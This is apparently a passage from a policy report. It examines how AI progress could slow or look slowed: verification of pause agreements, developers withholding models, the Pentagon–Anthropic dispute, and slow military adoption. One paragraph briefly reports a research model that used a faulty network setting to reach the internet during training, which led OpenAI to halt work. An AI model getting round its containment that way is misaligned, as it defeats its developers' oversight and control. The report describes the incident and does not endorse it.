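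The two governments would also have to agree in advance on what counts as proof of a breach. The Soviet government announced its nuclear tests in 1961, and the explosions were easy to detect, but an undeclared building that draws 15 megawatts might be a secret laboratory or an aluminium works. If the governments start debating the standard of evidence only after they find such a building, they could use up most of their warning time.

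## Developers that keep their strongest models to themselves

Research can drop out of sight even when there is no treaty to evade. If a developer trains a better model but doesn't release it, the public sees little progress, much as it would if the developer's methods had stopped working. But unreleased models are part of the frontier, so AI has slowed down only if the methods have stopped working.

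### How public and internal progress separate

A strong model is useful to its developer even if nobody else can buy it, because staff can use it to build the next one. In August 2026 Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding, long tasks and generating data. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic said it trains many exploratory models that it never means to sell. Model 2 was a smaller advance than Mythos had been a few months earlier, so a withheld model isn't always a large advance.

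Developers may hold a model back because it misbehaves or because criminals could misuse it. They may also want to use their chips for research rather than for serving millions of customers, and to prevent rivals from distilling the model.

Suppose all the leading developers have internal models three months ahead of their public ones, and then release nothing for nine months. If the internal time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it grows from about 70 hours to 400 hours, while the public one stays at 40 hours. Outsiders would see a nine-month stall, then a tenfold jump when one of the developers released its internal model.

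### What OpenAI and Anthropic held back in 2026

Nothing that extreme happened in 2026, but OpenAI did hold back GPT-6.1 Astra in late September, saying the model was not good enough at staying within what users had authorised. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

OpenAI did stop some of its work. On 20 September a research model in training used a faulty network setting to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI halted the training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, took this from a safety document that OpenAI published in November. After July's attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had also paused some frontier training for two weeks, and it did not restart one large run until 28 August, according to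 its *path to astra*. Apart from those 11 days in September, anyone who inferred from the missing GPT-6.1 that OpenAI had stopped work would have been wrong for most of the autumn.

On 24 November Axios reported, citing more than two dozen people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI and Anthropic both had unreleased models far more capable than their public ones. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* says that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only or to stop training new ones. These sources were anonymous and many were worried, which might have affected how they saw the models. There is better evidence for at least one model, because an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

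Neither company has stopped releasing models (Exame, *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas*, 2026). OpenAI released two on 17 November alone. One of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, is the first model it has released that meets its "High" threshold for helping to improve AI (thezvi, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Publicly available models are therefore still improving, though they remain some distance behind the strongest unreleased ones.

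### The cryptography research

In July Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which describes two new attacks on cryptographic algorithms, the mathematical methods that keep data private. Neither attack threatened any system in use.

By December the companies were much less open. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the new American "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics to withstand quantum computers. The companies withheld their methods and the dates of the discoveries.

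The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had known for some time. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough compute. The government asked them to pause this work, partly because some intelligence officials feared that China would steal it.

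Reports disagree on whether they did pause. Faisal's *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (2026), citing Reuters, says all three leading companies did, with Anthropic in a holding pattern since October and Google at a near standstill from November. But AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) reads the joint statement as a sign that tests were continuing. The statement announces no pause and repeats a cryptographer's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Both accounts could be true if the companies had stopped looking for new attacks but still tested each model before release. Even in the United States, where reporters were calling everyone involved, outsiders could not establish whether one line of research had stopped.

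This matters to any ministry that must judge how long its messages will stay secret, because an enemy can record encrypted traffic now and read it years later. In November, an ally that relied on published attacks would have underestimated the risk. It could have learned more from how the people who knew about the weaknesses were protecting their own systems. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to spend several years moving to post-quantum cryptography, but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027.

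The NSA may make such gaps in the public record permanent. According to Faisal, it is considering security clearances for people who do sensitive code-breaking work at AI companies, and a right to see important findings first.

### What six months of silence is worth

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer has hit a technical ceiling. The developer then releases nothing for six months. The analyst judges that this would happen with probability 0.9 if there were a ceiling, and 0.3 if work were continuing out of sight. Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

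$$P(\text{ceiling}\mid\text{silence})=\frac{0.9\times0.2}{0.9\times0.2+0.3\times0.8}=\frac{0.18}{0.42}\approx 43\%$$

Out of 100 developers like this one, 20 would have hit a ceiling, and 18 of those would be silent. Of the 80 still making progress, 24 would be silent too. The silence therefore raises the analyst's estimate that this developer has hit a ceiling from 20% to about 43%, but continued progress is still more likely.

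The least reliable number here is 0.3, which fits a period when developers released nearly all their best models. If they start withholding most of them and the figure rises to 0.7, the same silence raises the chance of a ceiling only to 24%. Another six months of silence might add almost nothing, because a company with a policy of withholding models will keep doing so.

More evidence can change the estimate a lot. The table starts from 43% and adds one observation at a time. The probabilities are guesses and apply to a developer that has already been silent for six months.

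| Further observation | Probability if there is a ceiling | Probability if work continues | Chance of a ceiling afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its chip purchases keep growing | 0.6 | 0.9 | 33% |
| Its power use keeps growing | 0.7 | 0.9 | 37% |
| It stops hiring researchers | 0.5 | 0.1 | 79% |
| Its researchers stop publishing | 0.1 | 0.4 | 16% |
| It announces a result beyond any released model | 0.02 | 0.3 | 5% |

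Rising use of chips and electricity is weak evidence that a developer is withholding a stronger model, because a developer whose progress had stalled would still need more of both to serve a growing number of customers. The two also largely measure the same thing, so an analyst should not count them twice. Publications are more useful, because stalled researchers tend to write papers about what is blocking them, whereas those on a secret project publish nothing. The strongest evidence is work that no public model could have done, such as November's proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

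### How much of this is visible in China

Silence from a Chinese developer would currently be more informative, because the leading ones choose to release their models, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3. If such a firm had only a 10% chance of staying silent for six months while its work was going well, six months of silence would raise the chance of a ceiling from 20% to 69%.

Beijing could easily defeat that inference by telling its developers not to release their best models. An analyst who assumed they were still releasing them, as they did last year, would wrongly conclude that Chinese AI had stalled. A government might give that order precisely because its developers had found something useful.

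Chip purchases are only partly visible. Washington can count the Nvidia chips it licenses for sale to China, but it has to estimate how many smugglers bring in, how many Chinese firms rent abroad and how many Huawei makes. Satellite images can show a large site like Huawei's at Horinger growing, but not what its chips are computing. Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against ‘Manhattan Project’ race for AI superintelligence* (2025) cites RAND experts who point out that rivals struggled to gauge the progress of each other's nuclear programmes, and who expect AI software to be even harder to gauge.

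Monitoring hiring and publications takes fewer resources. Analysts who read Chinese can track job advertisements, where well-known researchers move, and the technical papers released with open models. A state laboratory would not advertise jobs, but researchers disappearing from conferences would be a clue, as missing physics papers were a clue to atomic bomb research in 1942.

American agencies can also draw on what their own country's developers have found in private. VandeHei dates the private talks about encryption to the summer. If Chinese developers are nine months behind, a cautious planner would allow for a similar discovery in China by the spring of 2027. It could well take longer, because the nine-month gap is between released models and the discoveries came from unreleased ones. Allies who don't hear about such findings can't make even this rough estimate.

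### Who gets access

In September OpenAI said it would at first limit GPT-6 Astra's strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Anthropic and Google have similar programmes for their best cyber models. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* concludes that developers deliberately keep off-the-shelf products a step behind what they have themselves.

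VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes slows their release, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. This could become a licensing system without published rules. Investors were already complaining in June about case-by-case decisions on who could use frontier models, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Most of the American armed forces have access closer to that of ordinary customers. The Pentagon wants its staff to have new models within 30 days of their public release, but that target doesn't cover models that are never released.

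Close allies hear about some of what these models find. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* reports that the technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the cryptographic discovery was new and valid. He could hardly have vouched for it without seeing some of the evidence. But hearing about a finding is much less useful than having access to the model that produced it, and an ally with weaker intelligence ties might not even be told.

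Suppose the leading American developers stop releasing general models in May 2027. A year later, the navy that scrapped its minehunters has seen no improvement, and its ministry concludes that AI has reached its limit. It orders uncrewed boats with fixed software, good enough for sandy seabeds, and cancels trials of anything better. In the autumn of 2028, a developer lets the Pentagon use a model it has kept improving in the meantime, and within months American boats can clear cluttered seabeds too. The navy's boats have the right sonar, but their computers are too small to run the new software, and only the contractor has the means to change the software on board. Room for a bigger computer and the right to replace the software would have added little to the price of the order, and would have been worth having even if AI had reached its limit.

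The navy might also benefit from a withheld model without having direct access to it. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that one idea under discussion is to offer the best systems only through business, scientific and mathematical applications. A developer could then use the model to turn the navy's sonar recordings into a finished mine detector. But the navy would have to give a foreign company some of its most sensitive data and rely on that company for every update.

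### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A supplier can also refuse to allow particular uses of a model it has already sold. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) describes how the two later fell out over terms. Anthropic wanted assurances that Claude would not be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes.

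In February 2026 President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security, and the Pentagon began to remove Claude from its systems. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. The designation barred contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for the Pentagon.

Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court, with conflicting results. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. She concluded that officials had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising them, and had no real basis for thinking the company would sabotage its model, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation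 by two to one. The majority read the law behind it, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, as not requiring a bad motive.

The Pentagon's case was about reliability. It cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's statement that a possible operation would break its terms of use, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Officials feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. The court's majority found this reasonable. It held that the question depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026), and did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions.

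Anthropic answers that it stated its restrictions openly. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, agreed that a contractor's honest enforcement of such limits isn't a supply chain risk under the law. In October the company asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending two days later. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to grant it, because the court had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

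The worry about reliability is a good reason not to put Claude in a weapon, but a weaker reason to stop a contractor from using it to check invoices on a Pentagon job. The government also acted inconsistently, because the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, was consulting Anthropic about encryption in the same months.

Losing Anthropic hurt the Pentagon less than it might have, because a rival had a comparable model. Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced a deal to supply classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). A technical ceiling would make suppliers even easier to replace, since their models would become more alike. Withholding the strongest models could make a supplier harder to replace. If one developer had an internal model a year ahead of everyone else's and refused to supply it, the Pentagon would have no equivalent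 to buy.

An allied navy has less choice and is not a party to the lawsuit. If its minehunter contractor also works for the Pentagon, the contractor may drop Claude everywhere to avoid maintaining two sets of tools. Any model could also refuse at a bad moment, because a question about how to disarm a mine's fuse resembles one about how to build a bomb. The navy should test each model on several hundred such questions before it signs a contract, and again after every update.

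## Slow adoption by the armed forces

AI could keep improving while armed forces fail to make use of it. To staff at a headquarters with three-year-old software, this would feel much like a slowdown. Most of the causes of slow adoption are within defence ministries' control, unlike a chip shortage or a stock market crash.

### A general in 2040

*The Future of Algorithmic Warfare Part III* (Jensen, Whyte and Cuomo, 2023) describes a scenario called "Stagnation", in which the American effort to bring AI into the armed forces fails completely. The scenario serves as a premortem, an exercise in which planners assume that a project has failed and work out why. It is set in 2040, when better chips and algorithms have improved civilian AI, but an Air Force general has just stopped a trial of automated airspace control, saying that human controllers and pilots need a bigger part in it.

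The armed forces adopt AI slowly mainly because officers who spent their early careers fighting insurgents concluded that technology changes war very little. They accept new gadgets but resist anything that would change how units fight, so aircraft still have cockpits and vehicles are still designed around the traditional size of an infantry squad. The general in this scenario made up his mind as a young captain, when one of his Marines crept past an automated sentry by holding a tortoise shell in front of his face and the sentry mistook him for an endangered animal. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, reports that real Marines have fooled an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees.

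Practical problems also slow adoption. Old contracts and legal restrictions stop the services from sharing the data that algorithms learn from. Battlefield networks are far slower than civilian ones. Software that recognises enemy vehicles needs pictures of them from every angle and in all weathers, which someone has to collect.

Jensen and colleagues say only that the chance of this future is not zero. "Stagnation" is much more plausible for a force that stays out of major wars. The officers in their scenario have faced insurgents and minor confrontations, but never an enemy who exploited their slow adoption. Ukraine's leaders also dismissed cheap drones at first, but changed their minds when the alternative was losing more territory.

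### The Pentagon's record in 2026

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to become "AI-first". The strategy from the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Pentagon, addresses most of the causes of slow adoption given in "Stagnation". Anyone who refuses the AI office's request for data has seven days to justify the refusal. A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any requirement not set by law. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a funding review, and suppliers must be able to deliver new models within 30 days of public release. Bandwidth problems are harder to fix by order, because an enemy can jam communications.

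The strategy also set up seven "pace-setting projects", including AI agents for battle management and new tactics for drone swarms. Each had six months, until July, to show something to its intended users. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the department missed the deadline and said nothing about the projects' progress. One of the seven, the chatbot platform GenAI.mil, was already running when Hegseth signed the strategy. Its two million weekly users would be about two-thirds of the department's three million staff.

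In November the Pentagon's AI office became the Super Intelligence Office. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* quotes the office's head, Cameron Stanley, as saying "We have moved beyond experimental prototypes." His claim is hard to check, and Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that experts want the office to publish the kind of information it used to.

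The war with Iran provides the best evidence against "Stagnation". In Operation Epic Fury, the American air campaign, officers used Anthropic's Claude through Palantir's targeting software, the Maven Smart System, to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. An intelligence official cited by Steckler said that staff had once processed fewer than 100 targets a day, and that Maven's capacity rose to 1,000 with image recognition and to 5,000 with Claude.

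American forces struck about 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or roughly 340 a day. That is about a fifteenth of what Maven could supply at its fastest, so finding targets no longer limited the campaign. Steckler notes that the bombing brought neither strategic success nor a new way of fighting. Claude was useful so quickly because it was added to Maven, which the Pentagon had been developing since 2017 and operators already used. Most of the seven pace-setting projects may not have that advantage.

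### What the auditors found

In *Actions and Opportunities to Implement Responsible Use in DOD* (2026), the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, examined how the Pentagon supervises its AI. By February the department had reported 378 uses of AI. Its 2022 plan for using AI safely and lawfully contains 64 tasks, and Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 were unfinished in April.

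The division that oversees the plan had filled three of its ten posts, and officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. The services and agencies do most of the work of supervising the 378 projects, but the council where they were supposed to share problems did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. That month the AI office stopped reporting directly to the deputy secretary and moved under the department's research chief. Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) quotes one of the office's leaders saying the move has helped it work faster.

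GAO also surveyed officials on ten projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Officials on six had found risks in using their systems in operations, and those on three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use. The sample is small and some projects were at an early stage, but monitoring matters a great deal if a system's model can change every few months.

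Hegseth and GAO disagree about what slows adoption. In his strategy, Hegseth treats testing and certification mainly as possible obstacles, and tells staff to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". GAO thinks good checks speed up adoption, because people will not use systems they distrust. One incident supports GAO's view. In 2024 the captain of an American warship fighting the Houthis in Yemen put off installing an AI software update, unsure about relying on it in combat. Although the Pentagon can deliver software within 30 days, it cannot easily persuade a captain to trust it. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that the Pentagon has accepted both of GAO's new recommendations.

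### One drone and eight bottlenecks

Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, sorts the obstacles to military AI into eight kinds and uses autonomous drones as the test case. The Switchblade, a loitering munition (a small flying bomb that can circle while its operator looks for a target), faced most of them. In 2023 the Biden administration launched the Replicator Initiative and promised thousands of cheap autonomous weapons and vehicles within 18 to 24 months. By the deadline in August 2025, the initiative had delivered hundreds of drones, most of them Switchblades.

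The technical problem was jamming. The Switchblade drone struggled in Ukraine, where Russian electronic warfare can cut the link between a drone and its pilot. A drone that could navigate and choose targets by itself would not need the link, but it would need a better computer than a small drone can easily carry. The best object-recognition software for small devices performs about 30% worse than the laboratory versions.

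Politics and bureaucracy then shaped what the Pentagon bought. Replicator's leaders tried to save time by using the services' existing money instead of getting a separate budget. They had some reason to avoid Congress, since the first head of the Pentagon's earlier AI centre left one funding meeting feeling "punched in the face for 30 minutes" because a congressional committee wanted every line of the request explained. But the services insisted on their usual contracts and chose the drones by committee. Two offices ended up managing the Switchblade, one for the aircraft and one for the munition. The officers involved in choosing the drones may also have lacked the technical knowledge to choose well. GAO found a similar problem beyond Replicator, where some federal officials had trouble getting data scientists to assess contractors' proposals.

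Steckler's best example of cultural inertia is an older drone, the RQ-7 Shadow. From 2014 the Army paired it with Apache helicopters, mainly to give the pilots an extra pair of eyes. The Shadow took too long to launch and could not fly in wind and rain that the Apache could handle, so some units left theirs at home when they went to war. The Army still kept the programme going until 2025, and in 2021 it named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for the squadron's commitment to pairing the two aircraft. Steckler suspects that a similar attachment to familiar, expensive equipment helped the Switchblade win its place in Replicator.

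The industrial problem is price and volume. A Switchblade costs roughly $100,000, while most expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000. American rules keep Chinese components out of weapons, and one manufacturer says this makes building drones in the United States a hundred times more expensive. Ukraine uses about 9,000 drones a day. At that rate, everything Replicator delivered in two years would last less than three hours.

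Limited testing helped the Switchblade reach the field quickly, but left it unprepared for the jamming in Ukraine. Ukraine now approves some new drones in two weeks, which works because the drones are cheap and soldiers stop using those that fail. More expensive weapons need more careful tests. But in May 2025 the Pentagon cut the staff of its independent test office by almost three-quarters. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that by February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 fast-track weapons efforts.

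Units also had to integrate the new drones into the way they fight, but Replicator gave them no new doctrine. Integration requires training too. The Army's new course for small drones lasts three weeks, while Ukrainian soldiers say a pilot needs about three months to become even minimally effective.

The last bottleneck is human oversight of each attack. Pilots of armed aircraft report having waited about five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s, and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. A drone that can identify a target in one second speeds up an attack very little if the commander takes an hour to approve it. But the delay can save lives. During the Iran campaign, an airstrike on a school in Minab killed more than 175 children and teachers, and the US military opened a formal investigation.

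Better frontier models would do little about most of these obstacles. Even the technical problem depends more on small chips and battlefield data than on what a model can do in a data centre. AI will not build the factories needed to make motors, but it might speed up the paperwork. MeriTalk mentions a Pentagon pilot programme that uses AI to accelerate contracting.

The obstacles can be overcome in peacetime too. SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps 15 employees, won a $30 million contract in summer 2025 for an attack drone called LUCAS. American forces were using it in combat less than a year later. The company had copied the design from Iran's Shahed, so it had a proven weapon to work from.

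### The minehunters arrive in 2036

The navy that scrapped its crewed minehunters could still be late in adopting AI even if the technology develops as it hoped. Suppose progress continues and in 2030, two years ahead of schedule, the contractor finishes software that can find mines on a cluttered seabed. The navy needs sonar recordings from its own waters to test the software, but the old ships kept almost none. That would not be unusual, since an American naval official says the US Navy captures only a minuscule share of the data its warships produce.

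The navy's testers can approve one version of the software a year, but the contractor issues four. A builder of uncrewed ships asked Steckler who would clean the engine intake when a seagull flies into it, and nobody has decided. The boats do not enter service until 2036. It would have cost very little to record the sonar data before scrapping the old ships and to ask their crews to help write the tests.

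### What a slowdown would do to adoption

Testers would benefit most from a slowdown. The Pentagon used to test a system once and then field it for years, and Kane and Chaudhry point out that this does not work with models that keep changing. Long tests are also a disadvantage when AI is improving quickly, because a newer model comes out before they finish. The table compares the time horizon of a tested model with that of the best model available when testing ends, assuming that testing starts on the day the model is released.

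| Testing takes | Horizon doubles every 3.6 months | Horizon doubles every 7 months | Stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 82% | 91% | 100% |
| 3 months | 56% | 74% | 100% |
| 1 year | 10% | 30% | 100% |

Hegseth's argument is reasonable at today's pace, because a year of testing would leave the armed forces with a model that has a tenth of the newest one's horizon. If progress stalled, they could test for a year without falling behind. Instructors could write a course that was still accurate when the students finished it, and officers would have time to learn where a model goes wrong. Kane and Chaudhry worry that operators will defer to a model because its recommendations are articulate and come with precise coordinates. Several years' experience of the same model's mistakes would be a good remedy for that.

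A stall could also remove the reason to hurry. Hegseth's strategy describes a race fuelled by "the accelerating pace of commercial AI innovation". If that pace dropped, officers who disliked the changes would have a credible argument for waiting. Budgets might also fall, as might private investment in defence technology.

A slowdown that ended the exaggeration about AI but left budgets alone would probably speed up adoption. *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026) describes a scenario called "Minority report", in which leaders overestimate the short-term benefits of AI and countries race for "phantom AI advantages" instead of getting better at using what they have. However, ministries have rarely kept their funding when expectations fell, and they lost it after the disappointments of the 1970s and 1980s.

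War may speed adoption more than either. The American military adopted the planning tool DART in the middle of the second AI winter because it needed to move an army to Saudi Arabia. Steckler expects a total war with an equal opponent to remove most of the eight bottlenecks, but possibly too late to build the factories or retrain the force.

### How much value is left in existing models

Nobody has measured how much of the potential military value of today's AI the armed forces have already obtained. A fifth would be a generous guess for the United States. Adoption has gone furthest in targeting. Office use is widespread, but it probably consists more of occasional chatbot questions than of headquarters reorganised around AI agents. The Pentagon has reported 378 uses of AI, or one for every 8,000 of its people.

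Cheap drones show how much armed forces could still gain without better frontier models. In Ukraine, AI-assisted navigation has raised the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%, though the strikes are still not very precise. A Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, supplies AI guidance modules for $300. If such a module brought the same improvement to a $1,000 drone, the cost per target reached would fall from about $6,700 to $1,700.

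A simple model with invented figures illustrates how much value an armed force might miss out on if AI progress stalled. Suppose existing AI could give the force 100 units of value, of which it has obtained 20. Each year, it obtains a fixed share of the remainder. If AI keeps improving, the total value available grows by 20% a year.

| Value obtained after five years | Absorbs 5% a year | Absorbs 10% a year | Absorbs 20% a year |
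|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier stalls | 38 | 53 | 74 |
| Frontier keeps moving | 50 | 75 | 115 |

Even in a stall, a force that absorbs 10% a year would more than double what it gets from AI. If stable models allowed it to absorb twice as much each year, it would do almost exactly as well as it would have with continued progress. If it lost its sense of urgency and absorbed half as much, it would end with only 38 units. A tenfold longer time horizon does not make most military work ten times more valuable, so the 20% growth rate is not as low as it looks beside a time horizon that grows tenfold in a year.

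Faster adoption by armed forces would not remove the limits of existing models. Small drones, for example, still cannot reliably tell a wrecked tank from a working one without a pilot, and better operator training would not change that.

### If both sides only absorb

Steckler draws on the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that a country's ability to spread a technology matters more to its power than its ability to invent one. If AI progress stalled, the United States and China would be a test of that argument.

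The United States would probably gain more than China in the first few years. It has used Maven in a real campaign, and Hegseth's strategy lists two decades of combat data among the country's main advantages. China has not fought a major war since 1979. Over ten years, however, China's manufacturing could shift the balance. Chinese companies have over 80% of the world's commercial drone market. China also supplies many of the batteries and rare earths that American drones need, and is on course to control the market for the simpler chips that run most of their functions. China would find it easier to match American officers' experience with AI than the United States would to replace Chinese factories. But China's army is large and has no recent experience of war, so it could easily have its own version of "Stagnation".

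Stable models would also be easier to fool. China is reportedly training soldiers in "counter-AI warfare", which includes corrupting an enemy's data and exploiting weaknesses in its algorithms. When models change every few months, a decoy that fools one version may fail against the next. In a stall, the same decoy might work for years, so testers would have to keep looking for such tricks long after they had approved a system.

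Ukraine has adopted AI faster than either of them, even though it has no frontier developer. In the first round of a Pentagon competition for over $1 billion in drone contracts, a drone from the Ukrainian firm SkyFall and its British partner scored 99.3 out of 100, more than ten points ahead of the runner-up. Smaller allies could gain a lot during a stall by buying Ukrainian drones and hiring Ukrainian instructors, though they would have to accept some Chinese parts.

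## Comparing the pathways and planning across them

Preparations for one kind of slowdown may be useless in another. Spare chips would be very valuable during a blockade of Taiwan but would help little if AI had reached a technical ceiling. The table compares the six pathways on the points that matter most to a defence ministry. The durations are rough judgements and assume that each pathway occurs alone.

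| Pathway | Warning | Likely duration | Do rivals slow equally? | What keeps improving | Who gains | Best signpost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical ceiling | Very little | Until someone finds a new method | Yes, once followers catch up | Prices, and the use of existing models | Followers and large manufacturers | Several tests flatten while compute keeps growing |
| Slower growth in compute | 1 to 3 years | 2 to 5 years | No, it depends which input runs short | Frontier models, but more slowly | Countries with spare electricity | No data centre has passed Colossus 2 by mid-2028 |
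| Collapse in investment | 1 to 2 years after lending stops | About as long as the halt in lending | No, state-funded developers suffer less | Models trained in data centres already under construction | China, and buyers of cheap chips | Developers cancel data centre orders |
| War over Taiwan | Days to months | 1 year after a blockade, 3 to 5 years if the factories are gone | No | Military use of installed chips | China, if the war is long | Gas tankers avoid Taiwan |
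| Law or agreement | Months of public debate | As long as the text says, or until someone cheats | Only if both comply | Use of existing models, and hidden research | Any country that does not slow down | A bill has the votes, or inspectors enter data centres |
| Withheld models | None | Until a developer releases one | No | The frontier itself | Developers, and governments with access | Results beyond any released model |

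Even the longest warning is short compared with the length of a weapons programme. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), major American programmes now take over 12 years on average to deliver a capability. A ministry that learns in 2028 that compute will be short from 2030 can still keep a squadron it was about to disband, but it can't design a different aircraft in time. Signposts are therefore most useful when a plan already includes a choice the ministry can make late, such as an option to order a second batch.

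False alarms are likely. After GPT-5 came out in August 2025, some commentators declared that AI progress was stalling. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025) pointed out that the model was on trend on several widely used tests, and that a stream of smaller releases had hidden how much models had improved since GPT-4. Six months later, the best models' time horizon was five times as long. Planners should watch trends over a year or more and ignore the reception of any single model.

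The longest slowdown might be a deliberate one. In *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo proposes a verified deal between the United States and China that would slow AI development for roughly a decade. He thinks economic output could still double every year during that time, so development would be slow only compared with the explosion he fears.

For threat assessment, the most important difference between the pathways is whether rivals slow together. If American progress slowed because of a technical ceiling or a law that bound only American companies, China could catch up within a year. If it slowed by the same amount under a joint agreement that both sides kept, China would still be behind when the agreement ended.

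### How one pathway can set off another

The British government has two slowdown scenarios, "Open Frontier" and "Slow Burn". In "Open Frontier", conflict causes a shortage of compute, which drives customers away from the leading developers and lowers their value, leading to a wider market correction in 2028. In "Slow Burn", credit becomes scarce after a market correction and many start-ups collapse, while the largest technology companies survive.

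A short war could cause a much longer slowdown. Suppose China blockades Taiwan from October 2028 to October 2029. By early 2029, lenders are holding loans on data centres that have no chips in them, and they stop lending for two years. Taiwan's factories restart at the end of 2029, but developers can't borrow money to buy the chips until 2031, so the slowdown lasts more than two years.

A technical ceiling could also cause a financial crash, because investors are funding the next generation of models in the expectation that it will be much better than the current one. The crash would then cut funding for the search for a new method, which would prolong the ceiling. It would be hard to tell from outside which came first. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Kritik Bakis, 2026), a reprint of a Foreign Affairs essay, Jake Sullivan, the former US National Security Adviser,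 and Tal Feldman warn that investors may panic and declare a bubble before AI has reached its full potential.

Some pathways would be milder together than separately. A crash would free chips and electricity, which would ease a shortage of compute. A ceiling would weaken the case for a law against runaway progress. But if developers failed, China could buy their intellectual property, which Sullivan and Feldman want the United States to prevent.

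A slowdown may also have causes outside the six pathways. In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota report on a workshop that a Canadian think tank and the Canadian government held in March 2025. They consider a stall unlikely, but suggest that a worldwide cyber disaster could conceivably cause one. Armed forces would then lose much of their existing AI as well as the prospect of better systems.

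### Whether to plan for the worst

*America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) argues that leaders should be ready for a crisis this decade, whether or not they expect much from AI. Chorev and Predd do not claim to know how the technology will develop, but draw on the record of recent presidents. The attacks of 11 September 2001, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine each overturned an American strategy. Officials could see many of the underlying trends beforehand but mostly failed to plan for the hardest forms they might take.

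In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) accept that a lack of money or diminishing returns could slow AI progress, but they call it risky to base security planning on a stall. They argue that existing AI already strains cyber defences and that earlier periods of apparent stagnation in AI ended in rapid advances.

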